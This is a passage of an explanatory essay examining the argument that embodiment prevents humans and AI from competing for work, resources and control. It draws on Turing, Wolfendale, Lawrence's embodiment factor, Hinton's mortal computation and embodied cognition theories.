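# Embodiment and competition between human and artificial intelligence

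## What is the argument that a body keeps humans and AI from competing?

The argument from embodiment is that humans and artificial intelligence (AI) systems will not really compete, because humans have bodies and AI systems do not. Some people apply it to present software, and others to anything engineers could ever build. The ideas behind it are older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He could limit the hope to intellectual fields because his paper separates what people do with their minds from what they do with their bodies.

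Turing used the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, to separate physical from intellectual capacities. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and has to work out which is which, without seeing, touching or hearing either of them. Turing counted this as a merit of the test because it drew a "fairly sharp line" between the two kinds of capacity. He did not want to mark a machine down for doing badly in a beauty contest, just as he would not mark a man down for losing a race against an aeroplane.

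Turing also asked how a machine might come to play the game well, and proposed building something like a child's mind and then educating it. The machine would have no legs, so nobody could send it out to fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. Turing was not too concerned about this. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood, as evidence that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. But Keller had her sense of touch, and her teacher spelled words into her hand. Her case shows that a pupil can learn without some of the senses, but not whether a pupil could learn without any.

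Turing also saw a possible role for bodies. At the end of the paper he described another approach, giving the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and thought researchers should try both. He had been more favorable to bodies two years earlier. *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, recounts that Turing's 1948 paper *Intelligent Machinery* described a robot with television cameras, microphones and wheels, controlled by a large computer some distance away. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but set it aside as too slow and impractical. He suggested starting with games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics, which a "brain" could attempt more or less without a body. On Brooks's account, much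 of early AI research followed that list. Engineers initially left the body out because it was hard to build, and nobody had shown that a machine could not have one.

### The kinds of AI system

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text, mainly by repeatedly predicting how a passage continues. A user types a question and the model returns text. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one.

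An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a programmer's command line. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses the next action, until the job is finished or somebody stops it.

A robot is a machine with sensors and motors controlled by a computer. The computer need not be inside the robot. Brooks mentions research robots whose "brains" are in racks of ordinary computers nearby or in a remote data centre.

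Most people who make the argument from embodiment seem to have bodiless systems in mind, meaning language models and agents that have no sensors or limbs of their own.

### Competition for work, resources and control

Two parties compete when both seek or use something and one party's having it leaves less for the other. They can compete for a job or a gold medal in this sense, but not for knowledge of a mathematical proof, since one reader's learning it takes nothing away from the next. The parties need not dislike each other or even be aware of each other. Two trees compete for sunlight when the taller one shades the shorter, although neither wants anything. Parties can also compete over one thing while cooperating over another. For example, a translator may use an AI system to get through her drafts faster and also lose a client to it.

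Competition for work is over tasks and the pay attached to them. Suppose the owner of a furniture shop needs her catalogue translated into Spanish. If she uses a language model instead of hiring a freelance translator, the translator loses the fee and the company that runs the model gets paid. Someone could fairly say that the translator's real competitor is the company rather than the model, but the translator loses the same fee either way.

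Competition for resources means competition for inputs such as energy, land and water. A data centre and households in a nearby town may draw on the same power stations. When supply is tight, the data centre's demand leaves the households with less electricity or makes them pay more for it.

Competition for control is over who decides what happens. A bank can give the final decision on a loan application to a loan officer, or to a program that merely informs the officer. When the two disagree, only one decision takes effect. The larger worry about AI is that people might lose this kind of control over much more than loans.

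These kinds of competition can occur separately. A system might take a lot of work from people without making any important decisions, and a data centre uses electricity whether or not its programs do anyone's job well.

### Who is more intelligent is a different matter

Much of the public dispute about humans and AI is over which is more intelligent, and by what measure. People easily go from comparing the two to assuming they compete, which causes a lot of confusion.

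In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), a linguist and a biologist at the University of Western Australia, argue that comparing the two "as though they are competing on the same terms" is a category error. Human intelligence, they argue, is social, embodied and collective. Scientists depend on shared methods, peer review and institutions, and groups that communicate well can outperform their most capable members. Infants learn through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, and this experience grounds the abstract reasoning that comes later. A language model instead learns patterns from a narrow range of text. About 80% of online content is in ten of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. On this view, comparing a model's exam score with one person's measures the wrong thing.

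Even if they are right about all of this, the shop owner still has to decide who translates her catalogue. She will look at the price and the quality of the Spanish, not at whether the model has intelligence in the full human sense. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger seem to accept that a system can affect labour without sharing in the collective intelligence of humanity, because they name "labour impacts" among the real issues that inflated claims distract from.

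In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman". She once asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Bengio's website defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". OpenAI similarly defines its goal, artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Vallor thinks this idea of a person is too narrow because it leaves out whatever has no market price. She notes that people do not call cheetahs superhuman, although cheetahs outrun everyone, and that lifting heavy things does not make a forklift superhuman.

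Vallor has a point about the word. But a forklift does take over work that porters used to do, without being more than human in any respect that matters. A definition based on economically valuable work may be a poor account of intelligence, but it describes quite well what people and machines would compete to be paid for. Vallor herself objects to systems she considers mindless replacing people in media, design and the arts, so she clearly accepts that they can take our place even though she doubts they are our equals.

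Comparing human and AI abilities is still somewhat relevant to whether they compete. If a job requires an ability that AI systems lack, that is a reason to expect people to keep the job. But a worse performer can displace a better one by being cheaper, and a better performer may displace no one, as with cheetahs, which outrun people but don't enter their races.

### The argument in steps

Cindy Engel (2024), in *The Advantage of Having a Body?*, comes close to stating the argument outright. She had proposed in a book that our bodies help us understand other people, because we imperceptibly copy the expressions we see and so feel something of what the other person feels. She suggested that this difference between humans and AI might save us from subordination to a superintelligent AI, but she later decided that it "looks like a weak hope". She changed her mind because of the 2016 match at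 the board game Go between the champion Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind. Lee won one game out of five. Engel thinks he lost because he had always unconsciously read his opponents' body language, an embodied skill that failed him against a program with no body. This is her interpretation, and other causes are surely possible, starting with the program's strength at Go.

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

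1. Humans have bodies and AI systems do not.
2. This difference is necessary, meaning that no engineering could remove it.
3. Competing requires something that only a body gives.
4. Therefore humans and AI systems will not compete.

The conclusion follows from the premises, provided that "body" means the same thing in each. The word has several senses, and a premise that is true in one sense may be false in another. Most of the disagreement, though, is over what the "something" in step 3 is, and people who make the argument give at least four different answers.

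### What a body would have to provide

One answer is that if thinking well requires a body, a bodiless system will never think well enough to be a rival. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*, reports on a paper in *Neuron* by a team of neuroscientists led by the University of Southern California. The lack of a body may explain why AI systems that handle images and video as well as text still fail at tasks most people find effortless. The researchers propose giving the next generation of AI a form of embodiment. This proposal supports step 3 of the argument but weakens step 2, since it assumes that engineers can supply what is missing. The appeal to intelligence also covers only some kinds of competition, since trees compete without any intelligence and a data centre can use up electricity without running clever programs.

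A second answer is the ability to act on the world. Turing accepted part of this when he wrote that a machine without limbs could obey only orders of "a rather intellectual character", such as an instruction to do its homework. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, he said that a digital computer can replace any rival calculating machine but "will not replace a bulldozer or a steam-engine or a telescope". On this version of the argument, people keep the work that needs hands, but machines can still compete with them at homework, translation, accounting and all other work that consists of taking in information and giving some back.

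Others have in mind the needs that come with a body. According to the encyclopedia entry *Competition*, biologists define competition as an interaction between organisms that require the same limited resource, such as food and water for animals, or light, water and soil nutrients for plants. Software doesn't eat, and if it doesn't need what people need, the two may have nothing to compete for. Even if that were so, it would apply only to competition for resources. The shop owner can still choose between the freelance translator and the language model, even though only the translator needs food.

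The remaining answer is that only a living body, which must keep feeding and rebuilding itself to exist, gives its owner anything at stake. An essay in Independent Australia traces human thought to "the body's struggle to maintain its own life" and notes that thinking quickly collapses when someone is cold, hungry or ill. An older version of the idea appears in a 1949 lecture, quoted by Turing, in which Professor Geoffrey Jefferson denied that any mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused, or be angry or depressed "when it cannot get what it wants". One could infer that a machine that wants nothing would not compete much with humans.

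Turing replied that Jefferson's standard, taken to its extreme, would keep us from knowing that anyone else thinks, since we could be certain only by becoming that person. His reply addresses doubts about whether machines think, but not the doubt about whether they want anything, which is more serious for competition. Still, the definition of competition covers parties that use a thing as well as parties that seek it, so anyone who argues that machines can't compete because they have nothing at stake has to explain why use alone would not be enough.

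Each of these answers needs its own evidence, so the clumsiness of robots, for example, does not show whether software has anything to lose.

### If a step fails

Robots seem to be a counterexample to step 1. A defender can reply that a robot lacks the relevant sort of body, perhaps a living one, but then step 3 has to be about living bodies too. It is much harder to argue that driving a lorry or stacking shelves requires a living body than that it requires a body of some kind.

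Without step 2, the argument shows at most that AI systems do not compete with humans at present, since systems that lack bodies now might later gain them. That is little use to someone choosing a career. Turing thought that people predictably mistake current limits for permanent ones. A man sees thousands of machines in his lifetime, all ugly and each good for one narrow purpose, and concludes that ugliness and narrowness are "necessary properties of machines in general". Turing gave the similar example of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

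Turing also suspected a motive. He wrote that we would like humans to be necessarily superior because then there is no danger of our losing our "commanding position". In the 1951 talk he noted that speakers on the subject customarily offered "a grain of comfort", some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate. He declined to offer one, and presented this as a statement of belief. Neither that belief nor his suspicion about motives refutes anyone, and some writers do argue for a permanent difference. Introducing his paper *The Human Biological Advantage Over AI*, Stewart claims that a limit of complexity will keep AI from ever surpassing humans in the one area that matters most, but he grants that AI will become better than humans at almost everything else. Even if his limit is real, that leaves a great deal of room for competition over work.

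Without step 3, the difference may be permanent and still be irrelevant to competition. When Turing defined the machines that could enter his game, he excluded "men born in the usual manner". No engineer can remove that difference between humans and machines, but nobody would infer from it that the two cannot compete for translation work. A defender of the argument has to show that having a body, unlike having been born, prevents competition, and has to do so separately for work, resources and control.

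If a step in the argument failed, that would not prove that humans and AI systems will compete. They might have different goals, there might be enough resources for both, or governments might reserve certain jobs and decisions for people. Those outcomes would depend on economics, law and the design of the systems, so anyone who expects one of them needs a different argument from the one about bodies.

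## Is lacking a body a necessary feature of AI?

A person who says that AI has no body may mean that no AI system has one at present, that no AI system could ever have one, or that an AI system need not have one. These claims require different evidence. One chatbot running on a rack of computers is enough to show that AI systems need not have limbs, even if most AI systems were robots. The argument from embodiment depends on the much stronger claim that no AI system could have a body, which no number of chatbots can establish.

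In *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, Wolfendale (2021) argues that some philosophers make a similar mistake about minds. They observe that human thinking depends on the body in a certain way and conclude that any possible mind must do the same. For example, people locate a noise using mental shortcuts suited to the distance between their ears, but it doesn't follow that all thinking consists of such shortcuts.

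Wolfendale also thinks that what helps us think need not limit what we can think about. His favourite example is a theorem by the mathematician Stephen Smale, which implies that a sphere can turn inside out without creasing. No physical ball can do this, and at the time nobody could picture how it would happen. Several mathematicians eventually worked out a way together, and one of them, Bernard Morin, was blind. Wolfendale sees no good reason why humans and AI systems could not collaborate in the same way, despite much larger differences between their bodies. This is a conjecture, since Morin lacked only one sense, but the example means that anyone who says such collaboration is impossible has to show why.

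### What people mean by "embodiment"

According to Wolfendale, advocates of embodiment have less in common than it seems and are united mostly by shared opponents, above all Descartes. They all object to the outsized role that philosophers have given to abstract thought, but for different reasons.

Some want to explain how thinking works. They point out that making a cup of tea in an unfamiliar kitchen is more typical of human problem-solving than proving a theorem, and hold that abstract thought grows out of such practical skills. Others object on moral and political grounds. Historically, people had time for contemplation because women, slaves and colonised peoples did the physical work, and a culture that ranks the mind above the body tends to rank people accordingly. Both positions stem from an older dispute about how mind and matter are related.

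Accepting the political complaint in full doesn't commit someone to any view about what engineers can build. If employers undervalue a nurse's manual skill, that is a reason to pay nurses more, but it doesn't show that a machine could never have hands. Wolfendale suspects that people often insist on "real meat" as a badge of authenticity, to rule out minds they would rather not admit. Like Turing's similar suspicion, this does not refute their arguments.

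One account separates three roles that a body plays in thinking. It gives the mind a physical form, connects it to its surroundings through sensing and acting, and gives it an immediate, practical understanding of those surroundings. A slightly different division is more useful for studying competition, because it also matters whether a party can die and whether it can be in two places at once.

| Sense of "body" | Do present AI systems lack it? | Must AI systems lack it? |
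|---|---|---|
| Being made of matter | No, every running system has hardware | No, and none could |
| Sensing and moving | Language models do, robots do not | No |
| Being alive | Yes, leaving aside experiments with living tissue | Nobody has shown that they must |
| Being confined to one body | Mostly, because software can run in many copies | No, though giving this up would be costly |

### Being made of matter

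In the plainest sense, a body is a physical thing in a particular place, and every running AI system has one. A language model, for example, runs on processors that sit in a building, use electricity and give off heat.

Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that intelligence does not require a body. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, which raises the objection that computers are embodied too. They concede that a computer occupies space, but argue that its physical form only implements a computation and is not a property of the computation, so an engineer can replace one computer with another without changing the result. They appeal to Turing's 1936 work on an idealised machine that can perform any calculation that any other machine of its type can, whatever either of them is made of.

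A program doesn't depend on any particular hardware, if "program" means the abstract series of steps. A sum has the same answer on a laptop in Leeds as in a data centre in Texas. But running the program still requires some hardware, just as cooking from a recipe requires some kitchen. The running system needs power and cooling, and it stops when someone cuts the supply. Its speed depends on the chips and on how far away they are.

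People compete with running systems, even if the abstract program is perhaps the right thing to examine when asking whether intelligence needs a body. Ma and Narayanan's own thought experiment illustrates this. They imagine a software agent that has to make a certain amount of money on the internet within a fixed time by selling code fixes, data processing and small programs. In a footnote, they assume that computation and energy are so abundant that running the agent costs essentially nothing. This simplification is fair in an argument about intelligence, but it leaves out the costs that would bring the agent into competition with people for resources. Even with this assumption, the agent competes with freelance programmers for work.

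Dumouchel (2019), in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, argues that a purely mathematical object cannot do anything in the world. An agent can interact with the world only if it is, or is part of, a material system. A withdrawal from a cash machine, for example, depends as much on the mechanism that dispenses the banknotes as on the software that checks the password.

### Sensing and moving

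Robots, however clumsy, are enough to refute the claim that no AI system could have a body in this sense.

The distinction between robots and bodiless systems is also not always clear. The same kind of language model can answer typed questions or help control a robot arm. Ma and Narayanan count an AI agent as sensing and acting in a digital environment when it fills in an online form and reads the page that comes back.

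Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) go further in *Glamour muscles*, arguing that choosing a movement in physical space is not different in principle from choosing an action in a more abstract space, such as language. A robot can gather its own data by moving around and trying things, which may help it learn about cause and effect faster. They regard this as a gain in efficiency, because a program that never moves could learn the same things from a large enough set of the right observations. They admit that producing such a dataset might take great effort. That could matter a lot in practice, because the dataset might never be collected, but it doesn't make the dataset impossible.

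If having a body means only being able to sense and move, then lacking one is a feature of some AI products, and this difference between people and AI disappears when a company sells an AI that can sense and move.

### Being alive

Beaulieu and Kriegman do not think that robots, however well they walk, are embodied in the sense that matters, which is continually negotiating the function, design and integrity of one's own body. The "glamour muscles" of their title are machines that copy the outward form of living things without taking part in their own design and maintenance. An organism grows its parts, repairs them and adapts them to its surroundings, and it will die if it fails. Engineers do this work for a robot. They decide what its sensors respond to and which movements it can make, and nothing the robot does will turn its light sensor into a smoke detector, even if smoke becomes the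 main danger.

They illustrate this with a phone. It can emit more and more urgent signals as its battery runs down, but not much happens to it if the owner ignores them. The phone "dies", then works again when someone plugs it in the next day. An animal that goes without food for long enough doesn't recover in this way. They note that the ability to fall apart isn't sufficient either, since whirlpools and soufflés also fall apart, but an organism acts to prevent it.

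Beaulieu and Kriegman therefore conclude that a program that could not move through space might, under certain conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. The program's existence would have to depend on what it did, its surroundings would have to be able to change it in ways that no designer had specified, and it would have to use those changes to keep itself going. Beaulieu and Kriegman don't claim that any existing program meets these conditions. They write that no existing language model will ever commit itself to anything other than language unless experts modify it.

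The example is surprising partly because of their definition. Someone who thinks bodies are for walking around will say that such a program has no body and only resembles a living thing in other ways. But the example does show that moving and being alive are separate, so a defender who means a living body cannot cite chatbots' lack of arms as evidence.

Beaulieu and Kriegman treat a living body for AI as something engineers could work towards, and they describe some early steps. In the 1950s the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and supplied energy for further growth only where a circuit's output showed the response he wanted. The circuits came to respond to sound vibrations, although Pask had not built any part of them to do so. More recently, researchers have made small "biobots" entirely from living tissue, and have connected living nerve cells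 in a dish to a simulated game. Beaulieu and Kriegman judge that most of these systems only withstand their environment and do not actively secure the conditions for their own survival. Robots also cannot yet grow new structures. These experiments are clearly far from producing an artificial organism, but nothing in them suggests that engineering could never produce one.

A better reason to expect the difference to last is that customers like it. A phone is more reliable if a night without power does it no harm, and few people would want a translation program that could die. Dumouchel similarly argues that the limits of present systems reflect what their makers want from them. People do not want machines that refuse a task because they feel they have done enough for today. These preferences may last a long time, but they can change, and one developer with different preferences is enough to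 make an exception.

A defender could also say that anything alive is by definition not artificial. The difference would then be necessary, but only because of how we use the word "artificial". If someone built a living machine that translated catalogues, the furniture shop's owner could hire it whether or not it counted as AI.

### Being confined to one body

A human being is in only one place at a time, which Dumouchel regards as central to human embodiment. He can sell shares in London from his desk in Montreal, but only because elaborate technical and social systems carry his instructions, and he cannot avoid also acting in Montreal. In most AI systems, by contrast, the calculation behind a single decision may be spread over computers in many places, and in his view it makes no sense to ask who or where the artificial agent is.

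Dumouchel concludes that when one program replaces many human decision-makers, a single point of view gains control. A hundred loan officers have a hundred points of view, so an applicant whom one of them turns down may persuade another. If one program handles every application instead, people lose the chance of a dissenting opinion at every branch at the same time. Dumouchel also thinks that only individuals can bear responsibility or be punished, which may be a reason to leave some decisions with them.

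Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, tries to put a number on how confined an intelligence is. He calls it the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ rate of communication

An intelligence with a high embodiment factor works out far more than it can pass on, so most of its thinking goes unshared. An intelligence with a very low factor could share everything it worked out, and Lawrence says it would then arguably no longer be distinct from those it shared with.

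Lawrence assumes that a desktop computer runs at about 10 gigaflops, or 10 billion arithmetical operations a second, and has a connection that carries about 1 gigabit, or a billion bits, a second. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Dividing operations by bits gives a factor of 10. For a human, he takes an estimate that people talk or read at no more than 60 bits a second and rounds it up to 100. Nobody knows how much a brain computes, so he uses an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate one, about 10¹⁸ operations a second, which gives a factor of 10¹⁶. Lawrence compares us to a Formula 1 engine on tyres the width of a bicycle's, because the computer can send one bit for every ten operations and the human only one for every ten thousand trillion.

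### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) gave an even lower estimate, a typical rate of about 10 bits a second, based on measurements of human performance from almost a century of research. A fast typist, for example, writes two words a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. In one record attempt at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, the solver first studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one arrangement among all the possible ones takes about 65 bits, which gives roughly 12 bits a second. The rates in their survey range from about 5 bits a second for some laboratory tasks to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. By contrast, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can take in more than a billion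 bits a second.

Using 10 bits a second instead of 100 raises Lawrence's human factor to 10¹⁷. The computer's factor also needs updating. Suppose an AI chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and exchanges 10¹³ bits a second with neighbouring chips, which are round figures that roughly match the hardware in large data centres. Its factor is then 100. Both factors have risen tenfold, so the human factor is still about 10¹⁵ times the computer's, as it was in 2017.

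This agreement doesn't mean much, because the ratio divides operations by information, which are different kinds of quantity. Lawrence notes that many computers work on 64-bit numbers, but a chip that works on shorter numbers can often do more operations per second, which gives it a higher factor even if it communicates no faster. The figure for the brain is even less secure, because the number of operations needed to simulate something doesn't measure how much it computes. Simulating a falling rock takes a great many operations, but the rock computes nothing. Estimates of the brain's computing power also differ. *Artificial Stupidity*, an article about the limits of human performance, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of at most 10¹⁷ operations per second, which would bring the human factor back down to 10¹⁶.

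The bits are also counted inconsistently. Lawrence counts everything the computer's connection can carry, meaningful or not, but for humans he and Zheng and Meister count only what matters to the message or the task. If we counted everything that reaches a person's eyes, the human factor would be about 10⁹. If we instead counted only the chip's task-relevant output, at the few kilobits a second that Zheng and Meister expect of future machines, its factor would be nearer 10¹² than 100. The gap between human and machine would then be about 10⁵ instead of 10¹⁵.

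Other researchers argue that the 10-bit figure leaves out some of the information people process. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the result "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) similarly explains that the figure is low because it includes a cube solver's decision to turn a particular face, but not the grip, muscle coordination or corrections by touch that carry out the decision. A short sentence can also convey a great deal to someone who shares the speaker's history. Lawrence himself gives an example of a couple who understand each other while exchanging hardly any bits. A man comes home to find his partner sitting in silence because her mother is seriously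 ill. He goes to make her favourite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle, she knows that he knows.

Still, when we measure both in the same way, people exchange information with the world much more slowly than machines do. Zheng and Meister give a reason to think that slow fingers are not the cause, though this doesn't rule out the rest of the body. People who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If slow hands were the bottleneck, they would spend most of their time turning. Since bypassing the hands would not remove the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister predict that a brain implant of the kind Elon Musk's company Neuralink is developing would let Musk communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, a rate he could already reach by telephone.

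The body may have set the limit indirectly. The first nervous systems probably steered animals towards food and away from danger. An animal is in only one place and can make only one movement next, so considering a thousand routes at once would have been little use. Zheng and Meister suggest that humans inherited this way of thinking about one thing at a time. They offer this as one of several possible explanations, and it leaves open how the brain enforces the limit.

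"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" argues that roads and intersections suit creatures that process 10 bits a second. Once the last human driver retires, it says, engineers can rebuild them for machines that think at kilobits a second, and people will be well advised to keep off, just as snails should avoid highways. The paper predicts that machines will excel at every human task simply because computing power keeps doubling. This is a weak argument, since a faster processor doesn't by itself give a robot a better grip. But the snail comparison is useful because it shows that roads built for something faster can harm slower creatures even when nobody intends it.

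### Knowledge that can be copied

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, contrasts having one body with having many without relying on Lawrence's ratio. A neural network stores what it has learned as connection strengths, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A brain's connection strengths work only with the particular cells they developed alongside. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, calls this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A teacher can pass some of it on by getting a pupil to imitate her, but Hinton says education is slow and painful.

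Digital systems keep the weights separate from the machine that runs them. Engineers can put the same model on thousands of computers, let each copy learn from different data, and combine what the copies have learned by averaging their weights. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton writes that digital systems are "millions of times" better than people at sharing information, and gives this as one reason large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. He also calls such networks immortal because they can survive the destruction of their hardware if someone has stored the weights.

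"Immortal" is a slight overstatement. Stored weights do nothing without a computer to run them, and every extra copy needs more chips and electricity. Averaging also requires copies of exactly the same model, so two rival companies cannot simply merge what their systems have learned. Even so, machines have a very large advantage over people in preserving and sharing what they learn.

The freelance translator spent years learning Spanish, can work on only one catalogue at a time, and will take most of her skill with her when she retires. If a language model translates as well as she does, the company that runs it can serve each new client by starting another copy, as long as it has the hardware. The model could therefore take nearly all of her clients and push down the price she can charge the rest, whereas a talented human rival would take only some of them. Having only one body is thus a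 handicap in competition for work. The difference may protect her when a client wants her in the room or wants a particular person to answer for mistakes, but in most other cases it increases competition, contrary to the argument from embodiment.

AI does not have to be independent of its hardware. Hinton's concept of mortal computation includes artificial machines. An analog computer that exploited the quirks of its own hardware could pass its knowledge to another machine only through imitation, which is slow. Engineers could build AI this way, but they would have to give up the copying that makes digital systems so useful.

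Being alive is the only one of the four senses of embodiment in which AI might necessarily lack a body. All running AI systems are made of matter, some already sense and move, and engineers could confine one to a single machine. Nobody has yet built an artificial system that maintains itself as an organism does. To show that nobody ever could, a defender of the argument would have to identify something living things do that no artefact could.

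## Do embodied cognition theories rule out human-level intelligence without a body?

Theories of embodied cognition hold that the body shapes thinking or forms part of it. Barrett and Stout (2024), in *Minds in movement*, describe the idea they share as a "profound continuity" between moving around in the world and abstract thought. Most of these theories describe how humans think, and, as Wolfendale argued, it doesn't follow that every possible mind must think the same way. Some authors, however, do make a claim about every possible mind.

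The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, in his book *Embodied Cognition* (2011), distinguished three theses that researchers in this area defend:

- Conceptualisation: a creature's body shapes or limits the concepts it can acquire.
- Replacement: a creature's interaction with its surroundings does the work that older theories gave to internal representations, meaning models or descriptions of the world in the head.
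- Constitution: the body is part of the mind, and does more than send the brain signals and carry out its orders.

These have very different consequences for a bodiless system, and some theories support more than one of them.

### Concepts that come from the body

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people build abstract concepts out of physical experience through metaphor. We describe understanding an idea as grasping it, time as movement through space, and larger amounts as higher, probably because a pile gets higher as we add to it. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, notes that a system trained only on text has had none of the experiences behind these metaphors.

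If Lakoff and Johnson are right, a creature that spent its whole life floating in dark water, with no sense of up or down, might think about quantity differently and find it strange that prices "rise". But the theory doesn't imply that it couldn't count, or that it would be worse than us at arithmetic. Conceptualisation implies only that a system without a human body would have different concepts from ours.

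An AI whose concepts differ from ours could still be at a disadvantage in dealing with people. Oudeyer, who studies how machines might learn as infants do, says in an interview, *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), that many words get their meaning from the relation between what a body can do and the effects of doing it. A system without a human body would therefore have great difficulty understanding language as humans do. But he declines to say that intelligence in general needs a body. An ant's intelligence suits the problems that ants have to solve, and a body might matter less in an environment where physics mattered less.

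Language models are an odd case because they learn from text written by people with bodies. They can use metaphors based on physical experience, such as prices rising, without having had that experience. In Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, a debate between Luka Zurkic and Andreas Matthias, Matthias argues that written descriptions of bodily experience are enough to give a model a working understanding of bodies. He asked Microsoft's Copilot what bright red bedroom walls would feel like and how they might affect his sleep. The reply was that red might be too stimulating, with a suggestion to try a few red pillows instead. This is weak evidence, since many decorating websites probably give the same advice. A better test would be a question about the body that nobody had already answered in print.

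The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argues that when we think about something, the brain partly re-creates the states it was in when we perceived or used that thing. Thinking about a lemon would then involve a faint re-run of its taste, colour and feel in the hand. A language model has never tasted a lemon, so it cannot re-create the taste. But the theory is about how human brains store what they know about lemons, and it leaves open whether another way of storing the same knowledge would work as well.

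### Symbol grounding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a more serious difficulty, which is explaining how symbols can mean anything to the system that uses them. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every entry leads only to more characters. A language model that has learned that "fire" often appears near "heat", "smoke" and "danger" may be in a similar position. On Harnad's view, only readers give its sentences meaning.

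Harnad proposes connecting some basic symbols to things through the senses, so that words aren't defined only by other words. A system doesn't have to do this for every word. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description, and then identify one at first sight. This kind of grounding requires sensors and an ability to tell things apart, but it doesn't obviously require a biological body.

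Bakshi similarly concludes that a body is neither sufficient nor necessary for grounding. A robot with badly connected sensors would have a body but poor grounding, while a system without a biological body might connect its symbols to the world through instruments. His second example removes only the biological body, so it doesn't show that a system could ground its symbols without sensors.

Many current models handle images as well as text. According to Bakshi, Harnad argued in 2024 that adding pictures only turns the Chinese–Chinese dictionary into a Chinese–image dictionary, because the pictures are also just statistical code to the model. One could answer that the human eye also turns light into a code, in the form of nerve signals. But a stock of pictures clearly doesn't give a model the chance to do anything with the objects in them.

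Researchers also disagree about whether text alone could be enough. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that nobody can learn real-world meaning from the form of words alone. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2025) think the internal states of a text-only model could refer to things in the world. Ma and Narayanan describe both positions but don't choose between them, because their own argument depends only on the claim that intelligence requires some kind of grounding.

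### Acting without a model of the world

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is the best-known advocate of replacement. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he argued that AI researchers should stop writing programs that reason about descriptions of the world and start with simple machines that act in it. His robots had several layers of control, each of which linked sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, and another made it wander. None of the layers needed a complete map of the room, because the robot could always sense its surroundings.

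Brooks was giving advice on how to build AI, so his argument can hardly show that AI is impossible. At most, it suggests that engineers who try to build AI without a body will fail. Language models make this look doubtful, since they do a great deal without sensors or motors, although they depend heavily on text written by people with bodies.

It is also unclear why the interaction has to be physical, since an AI agent that edits a program, runs it and reads the error message is consulting its surroundings too.

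The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked early AI on related grounds in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought that experts rely on what he later called skilled coping, which means responding to a situation immediately, without applying rules. An experienced driver slows down before a bend without estimating the angle, while a beginner who has to think about it drives worse. Dreyfus believed that this kind of skill depends on having a body, with its needs and habits, in a familiar world, and that no list of facts and rules could replace it.

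The programs Dreyfus criticised consisted largely of explicit rules. Language models instead learn from examples, and nobody can write down the rules by which they choose each word. His criticism of rules therefore no longer applies to the leading systems, but his point about the body might still apply.

Ma and Narayanan respond to a worry they take from Dreyfus, that the world contains more detail than symbols can convey. They reply partly with Claude Shannon's theorem that a signal can be reconstructed without loss from samples taken at twice its highest frequency. People can hear up to about 20,000 vibrations a second, so roughly 40,000 samples a second capture everything a listener could hear. Similarly, above a certain resolution, the eye cannot tell an image from continuous sight.

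This deals with the worry about detail. But an experienced driver sees the road in no more detail than a beginner does, and drives better because he notices what matters. We can't determine from a theorem about sampling whether a machine could learn this from recordings, without ever driving.

### The body as part of the mind

*The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, introduced enaction. On this view, perceiving is something a creature does, rather than the passive receipt of a picture of a ready-made world. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that perception, in this tradition, consists of mastering how our movements change what we sense. For example, as we walk around a chair, its outline changes in ways we implicitly expect, and this practical knowledge is part of seeing a solid chair.

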